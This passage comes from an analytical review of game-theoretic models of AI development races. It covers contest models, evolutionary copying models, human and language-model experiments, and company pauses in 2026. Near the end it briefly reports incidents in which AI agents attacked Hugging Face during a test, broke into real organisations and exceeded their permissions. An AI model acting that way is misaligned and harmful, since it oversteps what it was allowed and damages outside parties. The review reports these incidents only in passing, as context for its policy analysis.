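Gan's main inputs (the 18 months, the 75% chance of disaster and the three companies) are judgements about a scenario, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figure of 69 months is therefore the result of one scenario, not a forecast.

The model also cannot be fitted to some plausible inputs. If racing companies would finish in less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50% research share an equilibrium. A short race packs the same danger into fewer months, so a company that speeds up avoids more exposure to dangerous systems. In a nine-month race, a company whose rivals chose 50% would do better by either slowing almost to zero or racing as fast as possible. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch run from 9 to 18 months, so some of them fall below the 13-month threshold.

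The fit also fails if the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 12%, because impatience and harm to others are then enough to push companies past a 50% share without any contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but argues that the model needs a higher figure because it assumes a full-speed race is already happening. That is reasonable, but someone who thinks even a full-speed race carries a 10% risk cannot use Gan's division between the two forces.

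The contest still matters when the fit fails. When Gan keeps κ at its original value and shortens the race to 9 or 12 months, the companies race even harder, with research shares of 95%. For races of 9 to 36 months, removing the contest first still closes about nine tenths of the gap, as long as the chance of disaster at full speed stays at 75%.

### What changes for two governments

Fudenberg and Koh do not test their suggestion that the results might apply to the United States and China. To test it, a modeller would first have to replace profits with something governments want. A government might lose more from its rival's progress than a company does, which would mean a higher β. In the example, raising β from 0.06 to 0.09 lowers the hazard at which joint pacing becomes possible from 2% to 0.5%, because when both governments race, neither gains much over the other. Racing is still an equilibrium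 up to a hazard of 5%, as before.

This is more encouraging than the basic model, where greater enmity makes racers less careful. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a racer gets something however far behind it falls, as long as there is no disaster. So the model leaves out a government that would rather risk disaster than accept defeat.

In a race between countries, a rule that restrains every company in one country still restrains only one racer if a foreign rival keeps going. In Gan's country model, a domestic limit of 0.06% on the research share would let a rival six months behind take the lead after about 14 months. If the leading country must stay ahead, the best constant research share rises to 2.5%, and the chance of a catastrophe from either country is 57%.

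A leader that is six months ahead can pause for 12 months before the follower catches up, because the follower gets most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. If the leader alone pauses for those 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, and a two-year one would lower the chance to 7% if the danger ends when one country finishes. If the other country carries on, the chance with the same two-year pause is 79%.

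A joint pause also becomes harder to police as it goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so a government that restarts in secret can catch up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years.

Gan uses this shrinking window to calculate how long an agreement can last. With the earlier payoffs of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 for advancing alone and 1 if both advance, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time, and thereby starting a race, reaches 32%. As the window shrinks, maintaining that chance takes more intensive inspections, which both governments have to fund.

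In Gan's example, the cost exceeds what the governments gain from the agreement after about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. If the follower also promised to match the leader's safety research, the agreement could last about 25 months.

Rivals that are closer together have less time for an agreement. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, which is too fast for one at the original cost of inspections. Publishing every finding might calm the companies within a country, but it would also help a foreign rival catch up. Halving what the follower learns from the leader would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15.

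The payoffs in this example are for a much less deadly race than the one in the rest of Gan's scenario. When Gan uses the scenario's own 80% risk, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. Its rival knows this, so inspections don't deter it from cheating. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts until about month 10. The two governments would have to maintain the pause for those first six months without a believable threat.

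## Modelling many developers that copy success

In most race models, each racer works out how its rivals will behave and picks its best reply. Evolutionary game theory instead models a population in which each member follows a habit, called a strategy, and tends to copy whoever earns more. Strategies that earn more therefore become more common, without anyone calculating an equilibrium or needing to understand the game.

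Most evolutionary models of the AI race extend the one that Han and colleagues released in 2019 and published in 2020. In that model, developers meet in pairs, and each pair runs a race of W steps.

### One race between two developers

In every round, a developer plays either safe or unsafe. Playing safe costs c and moves it forward one step. Playing unsafe costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is more than 1. (In this model s stands for speed, not for safety level.) The two developers also sell what they have built so far in a market worth b per round, which they share in proportion to their speeds. If s is 1.5, an unsafe developer takes 1.5/2.5 of the market from a safe one, or 60%. With b at 4 and c at 1, a developer earns the following in each round:

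| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The first developer to complete all W steps also wins a prize B, and two developers that finish together split it. A developer that is unsafe throughout has a chance p of a setback that wipes out everything it earned. The harm is private because the rival loses nothing.

Han and colleagues compare strategies by their average payoff per round. In their short race, B is 10,000 and W is 100. Two safe developers split the prize after 100 rounds, which is worth 50 a round to each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize after only 67 rounds, which is worth 150 a round. Adding the market income gives:

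| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | B/(2W) + b/2 − c = 51 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| **Always unsafe** | (1 − p)[sB/W + sb/(s + 1)] = 152.4(1 − p) | (1 − p)[sB/(2W) + b/2] = 77(1 − p) |

### When unsafe play spreads

Now and then, a developer A compares itself with another developer B. If they earn f_A and f_B on average, A copies B's strategy with probability

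$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}$$

where β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. With β at 0.1, A copies a developer that earns 10 more than it does 73% of the time, and one that earns 10 less 27% of the time. Very occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random.

Suppose p is 60% and 100 developers all play safe, earning 51 each. One of them plays unsafe and earns 61, so others start to copy it. When half of them are unsafe, unsafe developers earn about 46 and safe ones about 26, so the copying continues. In the end everyone is unsafe and earns 31, which is less than the 51 they each earned when all of them played safe.

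In a large population where random experiments are rare, the strategy that earns more when the population is evenly split is the one that usually takes over. Game theorists call it risk-dominant. Safe play is risk-dominant if

$$51+0.6 > (1-p)(152.4+77)$$

which requires p to be above about 78%. When the prize is much larger than the market income, this condition simplifies to p > 1 − 1/(3s). A similar calculation shows when developers earn more if all of them are safe than if all are unsafe. That requires p > 1 − 1/s, or about 33% when s is 1.5.

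| Chance of a setback (p) | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Safe alone | What spreads | What pays developers more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 122 | 62 | 0.6 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 60% | 51 | 61 | 31 | 0.6 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 70% | 51 | 46 | 23 | 0.6 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 90% | 51 | 15 | 8 | 0.6 | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues conclude that regulating a short race helps only when the risk is between the two thresholds, a range they call the dilemma zone. Developers come to act safely without regulation when the risk is higher, and forcing them to be safe when it is lower would reduce their income, from 62 to 51 in the first row.

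The game is a prisoner's dilemma at 60% and a stag hunt at 70% and 90%. In a stag hunt, an equilibrium model allows either outcome, but the copying model predicts only one. At 70%, a developer would have to be 81% confident that its rival was safe before safe play became its better choice, and at 90% it would have to be only 17% confident. Safe play spreads when the required confidence is below 50%, so it spreads at 90% but not at 70%. This result describes how common each strategy becomes over a long time, which *Humans Are More Diverse* notes is different from predicting an individual decision.

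More racers widen the dilemma zone. If developers race in groups of five instead of pairs, unsafe play spreads as long as p is below 94%, because one unsafe developer can take the prize from all the careful ones.

Threatening to retaliate doesn't help in a short race. Han and colleagues add a conditional strategy, which plays safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Strategies like this sustain cooperation in many repeated games. Here, though, a developer using it against an unsafe rival is half a step behind after the first round and never catches up. It loses the whole prize because, as in the basic model, even the smallest lead decides the race.

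### Long races, and too much safety

If the race takes a million rounds, the prize adds only 0.01 a round, so developers compete for the market instead. Two safe developers then earn 1 each and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p) each, so developers earn more when both are safe if p is above 50%. But conditional developers can spread once p is above 25%, because falling slightly behind no longer matters much. At a p of 40%, safe behaviour therefore takes over and everyone earns 1, although everyone would earn 1.2 if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage more risk-taking in such cases.

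This example depends on an odd feature of the model's payoff formulas. A conditional developer facing an unsafe rival is itself unsafe from the second round on, but the formulas assign it no risk of a setback. If it ran the same risk as its rival, conditional developers would spread only when p was above 50%, the same threshold above which safety gives developers a higher payoff, so there would be no excess safety to correct.

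Monitoring can produce the same result without that feature. Suppose p is 20% and each unsafe developer has a 50% chance per round of being caught, which costs it that round's income. A safe developer then does better than an unsafe one against either kind of rival, partly because it gets the whole market whenever an unsafe rival is caught. Everyone becomes safe and earns 1, although they would earn 1.2 if they were all unsafe. If the chance of being caught falls to 10%, unsafe play takes over and average earnings rise to 1.58. In a short race, this monitoring makes almost no difference, because a round's market income is tiny compared with the prize.

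These are gains in "social welfare" only in a narrow sense, since Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out customers and the public. In the short race with a p of 20%, unsafe developers earn about 10.6 more per round than safe ones. That advantage disappears if each setback harms outsiders about 70% as much as it harms the developer.

The case for risk-taking in a short race also depends on averaging payoffs by round. Two unsafe developers split the same 10,000 as two safe ones, but they get it sooner. Dividing by the number of rounds treats them as if they could immediately start another equally valuable race. If developers compared their totals for the whole race, safety would give them a higher payoff at any p above 1%, while unsafe play would still spread until p reached about 66%. Averaging by round is reasonable for a company that launches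 one product after another, but it makes little sense for a one-time race to AGI.

### Penalties, rewards and pledges

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let careful developers influence the speed of others. A punisher slows down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. A rewarder speeds up a careful rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Both slow themselves down by doing this.

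Suppose a punisher gives up 0.3 steps a round to take 1 step a round from an unsafe rival. The rival's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher overtakes the rival and wins. Punishment that slows the punisher this little reduces unsafe play even at low risks, where developers would gain more by playing unsafe. Punishment can also work when it slows the punisher a lot. If it stops both developers completely, nobody wins the prize, and punishers have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone. In most other games about cooperation, punishment helps only if it harms the punisher much less than the offender.

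A reward has to add more speed to the recipient than it takes from the rewarder. If a rewarder gives up 1.5 steps a round to add 3 to a safe rival's speed, rewarders have the advantage over unsafe developers once p is above 44%, compared with 78% for safe developers that give no rewards. But safe developers that accept rewards without giving any do better still, so rewarders remain rare. Unsafe developers can then displace the safe ones, and the cycle starts again. When the risk is low, unsafe play is as common with rewards as without them.

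Han and colleagues conclude from this that rewards are the safer choice when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and that penalties are more effective when the risk is clearly high. They treat lost innovation as the main danger of acting too early. If a technology could seriously harm outsiders, waiting to find out the risk may be the worse mistake.

A voluntary pledge may remove the need to know the risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers that can agree to be safe before a race begins. Only developers that break the agreement face a penalty. A developer willing to pledge plays unsafe if its rival refuses.

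Pledges work because refusing one gives no advantage over a willing rival. In the short race, two developers that keep their pledges earn 51 each, but if either refuses, both play unsafe and earn 77(1 − p) each. Leaving aside the small cost of making a pledge, pledging therefore spreads once p is above about 34%, which is also where safety starts to earn developers more than unsafe play. Below that, refusers do better, and nobody punishes them. In the simulations, pledges reduce unsafe play in the dilemma zone without suppressing it at low risks, whether the punisher is the other developer or an outside institution.

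Some developers may pledge and then cheat. If punishing a cheater sets the punisher back a full step each round, the punisher stops advancing while the cheater still advances half a step and wins. Cheaters can then survive in the population. The model also assumes that a developer learns within one round that its rival has cheated, which would be optimistic for companies that keep their best systems private. Because developers join only when safety benefits them, the pledge does not address risks that fall mainly on other people.

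Han and colleagues contrast AI with vaccines, where a company must show the authorities that its product is safe before it can collect the prize. An AI company can usually release its system without approval. In a short race, a similar approval rule for AI would be much more powerful than taking away a round's income, because a company that failed to get approval could not collect the prize.

### When some developers have many rivals

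In the models so far, any developer can race against or copy any other. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) places developers on networks, where each one races against and copies only its neighbours. The results hardly change on a grid where everyone has four neighbours, but they change a lot on networks where most developers have a few neighbours and a few developers, called hubs, have very many. On networks with hubs, unsafe play in short races becomes less common across much of the dilemma zone, though some need for regulation remains.

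Hubs matter because the simulations add up a developer's payoffs from all its races. In the short race with p at 60%, a safe hub with 40 neighbours earns 51 from each race once they copy it, or 2,040 in total. An unsafe hub of the same size does well at first, but once its neighbours have copied it, it earns 31 from each race, or about 1,230 in total. A small unsafe developer with four safe neighbours earns 244 in total. Safe hubs therefore earn more as others copy them, and small developers copy them even though an unsafe developer would earn more in each race against a safe rival.

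Cimpeanu and colleagues then make some developers permanently safe, starting with the hubs, which have the most neighbours. In the dilemma zone of a short race, converting the hubs sharply reduces unsafe play everywhere. In a long race, converting only the largest hub, one developer in a thousand, is usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where more risk-taking would have given developers higher payoffs.

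The benefit of unequal connections almost disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours. A regulator that wants to concentrate on a few large, highly connected companies therefore needs evidence that smaller companies copy a giant because of its total profits. If the smaller companies or their investors look at the return on each product instead, the giant's example influences them no more than any other company's.

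### Which racers learn by copying?

*Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a short summary of this model, describes its players as AI companies or nations. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* points out that there are hundreds of AI races, some between companies and some between countries, with goals ranging from digital marketing to military hardware. The model suits the marketing race much better than the military one, because many companies take part, launch products often, and can see which rivals are making money. Companies that do badly also lose staff and investors to those that do well, so successful habits can spread even if no manager deliberately copies anyone.

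Even for companies, some of the assumptions probably exaggerate the pressure to be unsafe. In the model, a careful developer doesn't get the prize when its unsafe rival has a setback, but a real company would often take over a failed competitor's customers. If the careful developer could go on to win, unsafe play in the short race would stop spreading at a p of about 54% instead of 78%. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most existing models assume the winner takes everything, while advanced AI may leave room for several products. If a careful runner-up received 30% of the prize, with the other assumptions unchanged, the threshold would be about 48%.

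The model fits two governments badly, because they have staff whose job is to anticipate what a rival will do and few earlier races to learn from. The threshold for safe play also rises when the population is small. In the short race, safe play has the advantage once p is above 78% with 100 developers, 84% with five, and 99% with two. When there are only two racers, each can copy only its rival, and an unsafe racer earns more than a safe rival at almost any risk. Copying then has the same effect as an extreme and unrealistic concern for relative payoffs. The result for five developers also suggests that the 78% threshold is too low for the handful of companies that build the most capable AI.

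Copying is also a poor way to learn about rare disasters. Developers in the model compare average payoffs, which already include the chance of a setback, but real companies see only what has happened so far. If one unsafe project in a hundred fails, most of the unsafe projects a company might copy will look like successes.

The model is weakest at representing shared harm. Han and colleagues test a version in which an unsafe developer's setback also takes away some or all of its careful rival's earnings, and the results for short races stay the same. But a careful developer that is losing to an unsafe one earns only 0.6 a round, so it has almost nothing to lose. The test leaves out disasters that also destroy the rival's other business or hurt developers in other races.

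A disaster that reduced every developer's payoff by the same amount wouldn't slow the spread of unsafe play, because copying depends only on the difference between two developers' payoffs, which an equal loss leaves unchanged. A company that calculated its own best choice would at least count its own share of the loss. To discourage unsafe play among developers that only copy success, a penalty would have to target the unsafe developers and come before the disaster.

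## Testing the models on people and language models

Some race models assume that racers copy successful rivals, while others assume that they calculate their best reply. Experiments can compare both assumptions with what people do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a version of the race from Han and colleagues' evolutionary model.

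### The game people played

Participants joined through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each represented a company competing with another participant's company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. As in the evolutionary model, safe development moved a company forward one step and unsafe development 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

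The company ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split it. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With the 60% cap, for example, a winner that had been unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of a setback. A loser could not suffer a setback and kept its income from the rounds.

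The first row of the table gives a player's points from one round, which are also the same as in that model. The other rows give the player's average points from a whole race, accounting for the prize and the risk, if both players make the same choice in every round.

| | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Safe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 1 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Whole race, 10% cap | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
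| Whole race, 60% cap | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| Whole race, 90% cap | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

With the 10% cap, unsafe play is dominant. With the 60% and 90% caps, the race is a stag hunt. A player who had to choose once for the whole race should play safe at the 60% cap only if it was at least 68% confident that its rival would too, while at the 90% cap 3% confidence would be enough. People who calculated this way would therefore be much more careful at 90% than at 60%.

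### Two predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely with the 90% cap than with the 60% cap, and they expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time with each cap, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they played.

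Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, all from the second round onwards.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% cap later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. Unsafe play rose to 64%, which differed significantly from the rate under each of the other caps in a simple comparison. But each cap was tested on different dates and with different people. South Africans made up 69% of the participants with the 10% cap and only 23% of those with the 60% cap. The differences are no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people respond to the size of the risk at all.

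The evolutionary model did badly too. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that the model's standard settings predict unsafe play 99% of the time with the 10% cap, 98% with the 60% cap and 2% with the 90% cap. Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation much weaker and random experiments more common to get closer to the real figures. With the weaker imitation, when a player compares itself with someone who earns 50 points more, it copies that person only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The adjusted model gets the direction of the differences right, but it has so much noise that it rules out very little.

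### Rivals' moves and falling behind

The experiment's best-known findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them only after their predictions had failed.

People tended to answer unsafe play with unsafe play. In a simple version of the regression, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a participant would be unsafe in the next round by 2.3, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. In a regression that allows for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout, the effect is smaller and just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). People also reciprocate in experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so this pattern may have little to do with racing.

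The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, with a p-value of 0.048. This result appears only in the regression that controls for a participant's first move, and only after a round in which both players had been safe. After rounds in which the participant had been unsafe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. In the simpler regressions, people who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make unsafe choices.

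A player's position in the race also depends partly on their earlier choices. Unsafe play is faster, so people who prefer it tend to end up in front, and winners in this experiment chose it 16 percentage points more often than losers. A cleaner test would put some players behind at random, for example by giving their rivals a head start.

Even if falling behind does cause unsafe play, the reason may differ from the one in Stafford and colleagues' theory, where a frustrated laggard gambles because losing is almost as bad as a disaster. In this game the loser can't suffer a setback and unsafe play earns more in every round, so a player who has given up on winning should always play unsafe and risks nothing by doing so. With the 90% cap, a player can even score more by losing. Against a rival that is always unsafe, staying half a step behind earns 16.6 points on average, while drawing level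 earns 6.8.

Every participant also had a rival and played for the same prize. The experiment had no group that developed its technology alone, so it can't show that competition made people less careful. It also doesn't test shared harm, since one player's setback never hurt the other.

### The same race played by language models

*Humans Are More Diverse*, released in August 2026, repeats the game with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Fernández Domingos and Han are among its authors, so it is not an independent check on their work. Each model played against a copy of itself, which gave 60 records per model.

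Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56% of the time. The figure was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The models also reacted differently to the risk. The table gives the share of unsafe choices over the whole race, excluding the first round for people.

| | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
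|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 made unsafe choices almost every time with the 10% cap and almost never with the 90% cap. Like the Gemini models, it chose more safely as the risk rose, as Fernández Domingos and Han had expected people to do.

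People also varied much more in how they played than any one model did. The researchers used a computer program to sort the records into common patterns of play. It found eleven, all of which occurred among people. All of Claude Opus 5's records and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into two of these patterns, both of which begin with each player making a safe choice.

A language model can match the human average without playing like people. GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of that average, but half of its records fitted none of the eleven patterns, and the rival's last move was a weak predictor of the model's next move. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival's moves much as people do, but it was unsafe less than half as often as they were.

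This makes language models poor stand-ins for people in race experiments. A researcher using only GPT-5-nano would conclude that racers are cautious, while one using only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would conclude that they are reckless. Mixing several models would add variety, but the average result would depend on the mix.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. The researchers added a description of the company's executive to the prompt. Changing that description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to unsafe play. The results of a simulation that gives its players personalities may therefore mostly reflect the descriptions its author wrote.

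It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The researchers tested understanding in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and got expected payoffs right only 17% of the time. When the letters P and Q replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", its choices depended on which letter stood for which word. Newer models may understand the game better, but their choices alone can't show this.

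The researchers also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model became steadily more unsafe as players were added, although many race models predict that danger rises this way. This is a weak test, however, because changing the number of players also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the prompt, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

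The paper does not treat language models as replacements for human participants. Language models could still be useful in pilot studies, where a cheap simulation might reveal confusing instructions before researchers run the experiment with paid participants.

### Older patent-race experiments

Economists tested race models on people long before the current interest in AI. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 patent-race model. The 2001 working-paper version reports only limited support for the theory. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. As predicted, competitors who were level invested more near the end, but investment rose with progress in general, which may explain this result.

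These findings matter for AI race models that predict a laggard will become discouraged and drop out, because people may keep competing for longer than they would in equilibrium. But the experiment can't show how they would handle safety, since its competitors chose only how much to invest. A more recent paper of this kind, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), adds companies' ability to use outside knowledge.

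### Role-played races

Players in all these experiments choose from a short list of options, whereas role-playing exercises let them try almost anything. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, played between 2020 and 2024. Two teams represent governments and two represent technology companies. In each turn, a team divides up its AI research and chooses up to two policy actions, which it can keep secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

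When all research was public, the companies almost always started racing each other. In most games, governments also competed through companies they supported, and in a large minority they raced directly. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, and when they did, at least one team usually broke the agreement.

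The exercise also separates companies from governments more than most race models do. American companies hid their actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies did. The Chinese government and company teams often sat at the same table and planned together without being told to. A modeller might therefore treat a government and its companies as one racer in China but as several in the United States.

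The games are weak evidence of how often such things would happen. The findings are the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already belonged to groups interested in AI risk.

Some of the patterns also come from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments took the initiative. An American government that tries to nationalise a company has to pass extra checks. After an agreement, the facilitator may ask each team in private whether it will comply, which could prompt players to consider cheating. The games are more useful for finding moves that a model has left out, such as espionage, sabotage and nationalisation.

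### Does the label alone matter?

None of these studies shows whether people race differently when they represent a government than when they represent a company. The participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment all represented companies, and the governments in Intelligence Rising have different powers from the companies. A limited search found no experiment that changes only whether the players are called governments or companies. The closest study is *Framing the Game* (2025), by Isaac Robinson and John Burden, which *Humans Are More Diverse* cites. It used a prisoner's dilemma rather than a race, and tested language models rather than people. The models' choices changed substantially with the topic, the actors and the setting, although the underlying game stayed the same.

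A fairly simple direct test could repeat the human experiment with the 60% cap, telling half the pairs that they are companies and the other half that they are governments. The instructions would otherwise be identical. Researchers would have to remove the phrase "technological supremacy", since it may already make a company sound like a state. They would assign the labels at random within the same sessions so that the two groups did not differ in other ways.

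The basic model predicts no difference between the two groups. The first round is the best place to look for one, because nobody has yet seen a rival's move and each person's choice is independent of the others. If 50% of people playing as companies started unsafe and 60% of those playing as governments did, an experiment would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. That total is more than twice the number of people who completed the 2026 experiment. Detecting a gap of 15 percentage points would require only about 170 people in each group.

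Two extra questions could help explain any gap. After making their first choice, but before seeing their rival's, participants could estimate the chance that the rival had been safe. At the end, they could say whether they would give up 1 point to reduce the rival's score by 3. If participants labelled as governments were more pessimistic about their rivals but no more willing to hurt them, the label would be affecting choices through mistrust rather than concern for relative payoffs.

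The same experiment could also vary the payoffs. Under each label, half the pairs would play with private harm, as before, and half with a setback that wiped out both players' earnings. If the type of harm changed people's choices much more than the label did, modellers would have better grounds for using the same equations for companies and governments and changing only the numbers.

Even a clear result would mainly show how members of the public think a government behaves. Company executives and government officials would be more informative participants, but it would be hard to recruit several hundred of them. A smaller group could at least show whether the label shifts their choices in the same direction as the public's.

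## Comparing the predictions with what companies and governments did

Researchers cannot choose a real company's rivals or rerun a race between two governments. But what companies and governments did in 2026 can be evidence against a model if its prediction was clear beforehand and the events have no simpler explanation.

### How close the racers are

To make predictions, a race model needs the number of racers and the gap between them. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) puts four big AI companies at the front. In November 2026, Amodei said that the leading American companies were usually a few months apart at most, and that they usually led Chinese models by no more than a year (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He was explaining the downside of a delay, so he had a reason to make his rivals sound close.

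Leads can also shrink quickly. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's estimate that the delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

These gaps give a rough estimate of how much a company loses by slowing down. In Gan's contest between three evenly matched companies, one that finishes six weeks after its rivals has a 31% chance of winning the prize instead of 33%. A four-month delay lowers the chance to 27%. Falling behind China is a smaller risk, because in Gan's country model a rival six months behind needs a year to catch up even if the leader stops completely. An American company that pauses for a few weeks therefore mainly risks falling behind other American companies.

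The basic model, in which even the smallest lead always wins the race, predicts that companies this close together would take almost no safety precautions if they knew each other's capabilities. That prediction looks too pessimistic. Anthropic (2026) reports that in May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, at reasonable cost and without a common rule requiring them. Luck in research or fairly mild consequences of losing could explain the difference.

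### Slowing down alone

In a prisoner's dilemma, no company slows down while its rivals keep going. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may do so if the hazard is high enough that slowing down benefits it regardless of what its rival does. If one company pauses alone, that is evidence against the prisoner's dilemma, unless pausing puts it at no disadvantage or it has some other reason to pause.

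Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 fits the prediction well. The company had promised to stop training any model that passed a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge, and quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

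Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, describes a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it says this has not happened yet. The company was responding to what it expected rivals to do, as a racer in an equilibrium model would, rather than copying a rival that had already profited from carelessness.

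Anthropic had reasons besides competition. It found that tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade anyone else to act. Some of the strictest safeguards were beyond any single company, and a RAND report had described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

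What replaced the pledge resembles the models more closely than the pledge did. Once its models can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, Anthropic promises to delay development in either of these situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
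- It has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

The promise about a lead matches the basic model, where a leader can be more careful the further ahead it is. The promise about careful competitors matches how a player behaves in a stag hunt. Neither promise applies in a close race against careless rivals, which is the most dangerous case in the basic model. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing then, but it has not promised to do so.

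Within months, both leading American companies had slowed some of their work without any such agreement, so the prediction that no company slows alone is false if taken literally. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Later that month, Anthropic announced that it had suspended some of its riskier training and its outside cybersecurity tests. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

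But most of these decisions followed incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations. A company whose system has just attacked someone faces lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it may pause to limit the harm to itself even if it expects to fall behind. The shelved release has a similar explanation, because a model that exceeds its permissions is a liability for whoever sells it. Companies may also have been preparing for rules they expected soon. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag. Siegler noted that there was no formal agreement, but that the White House planned to vet the most advanced models before wide release.

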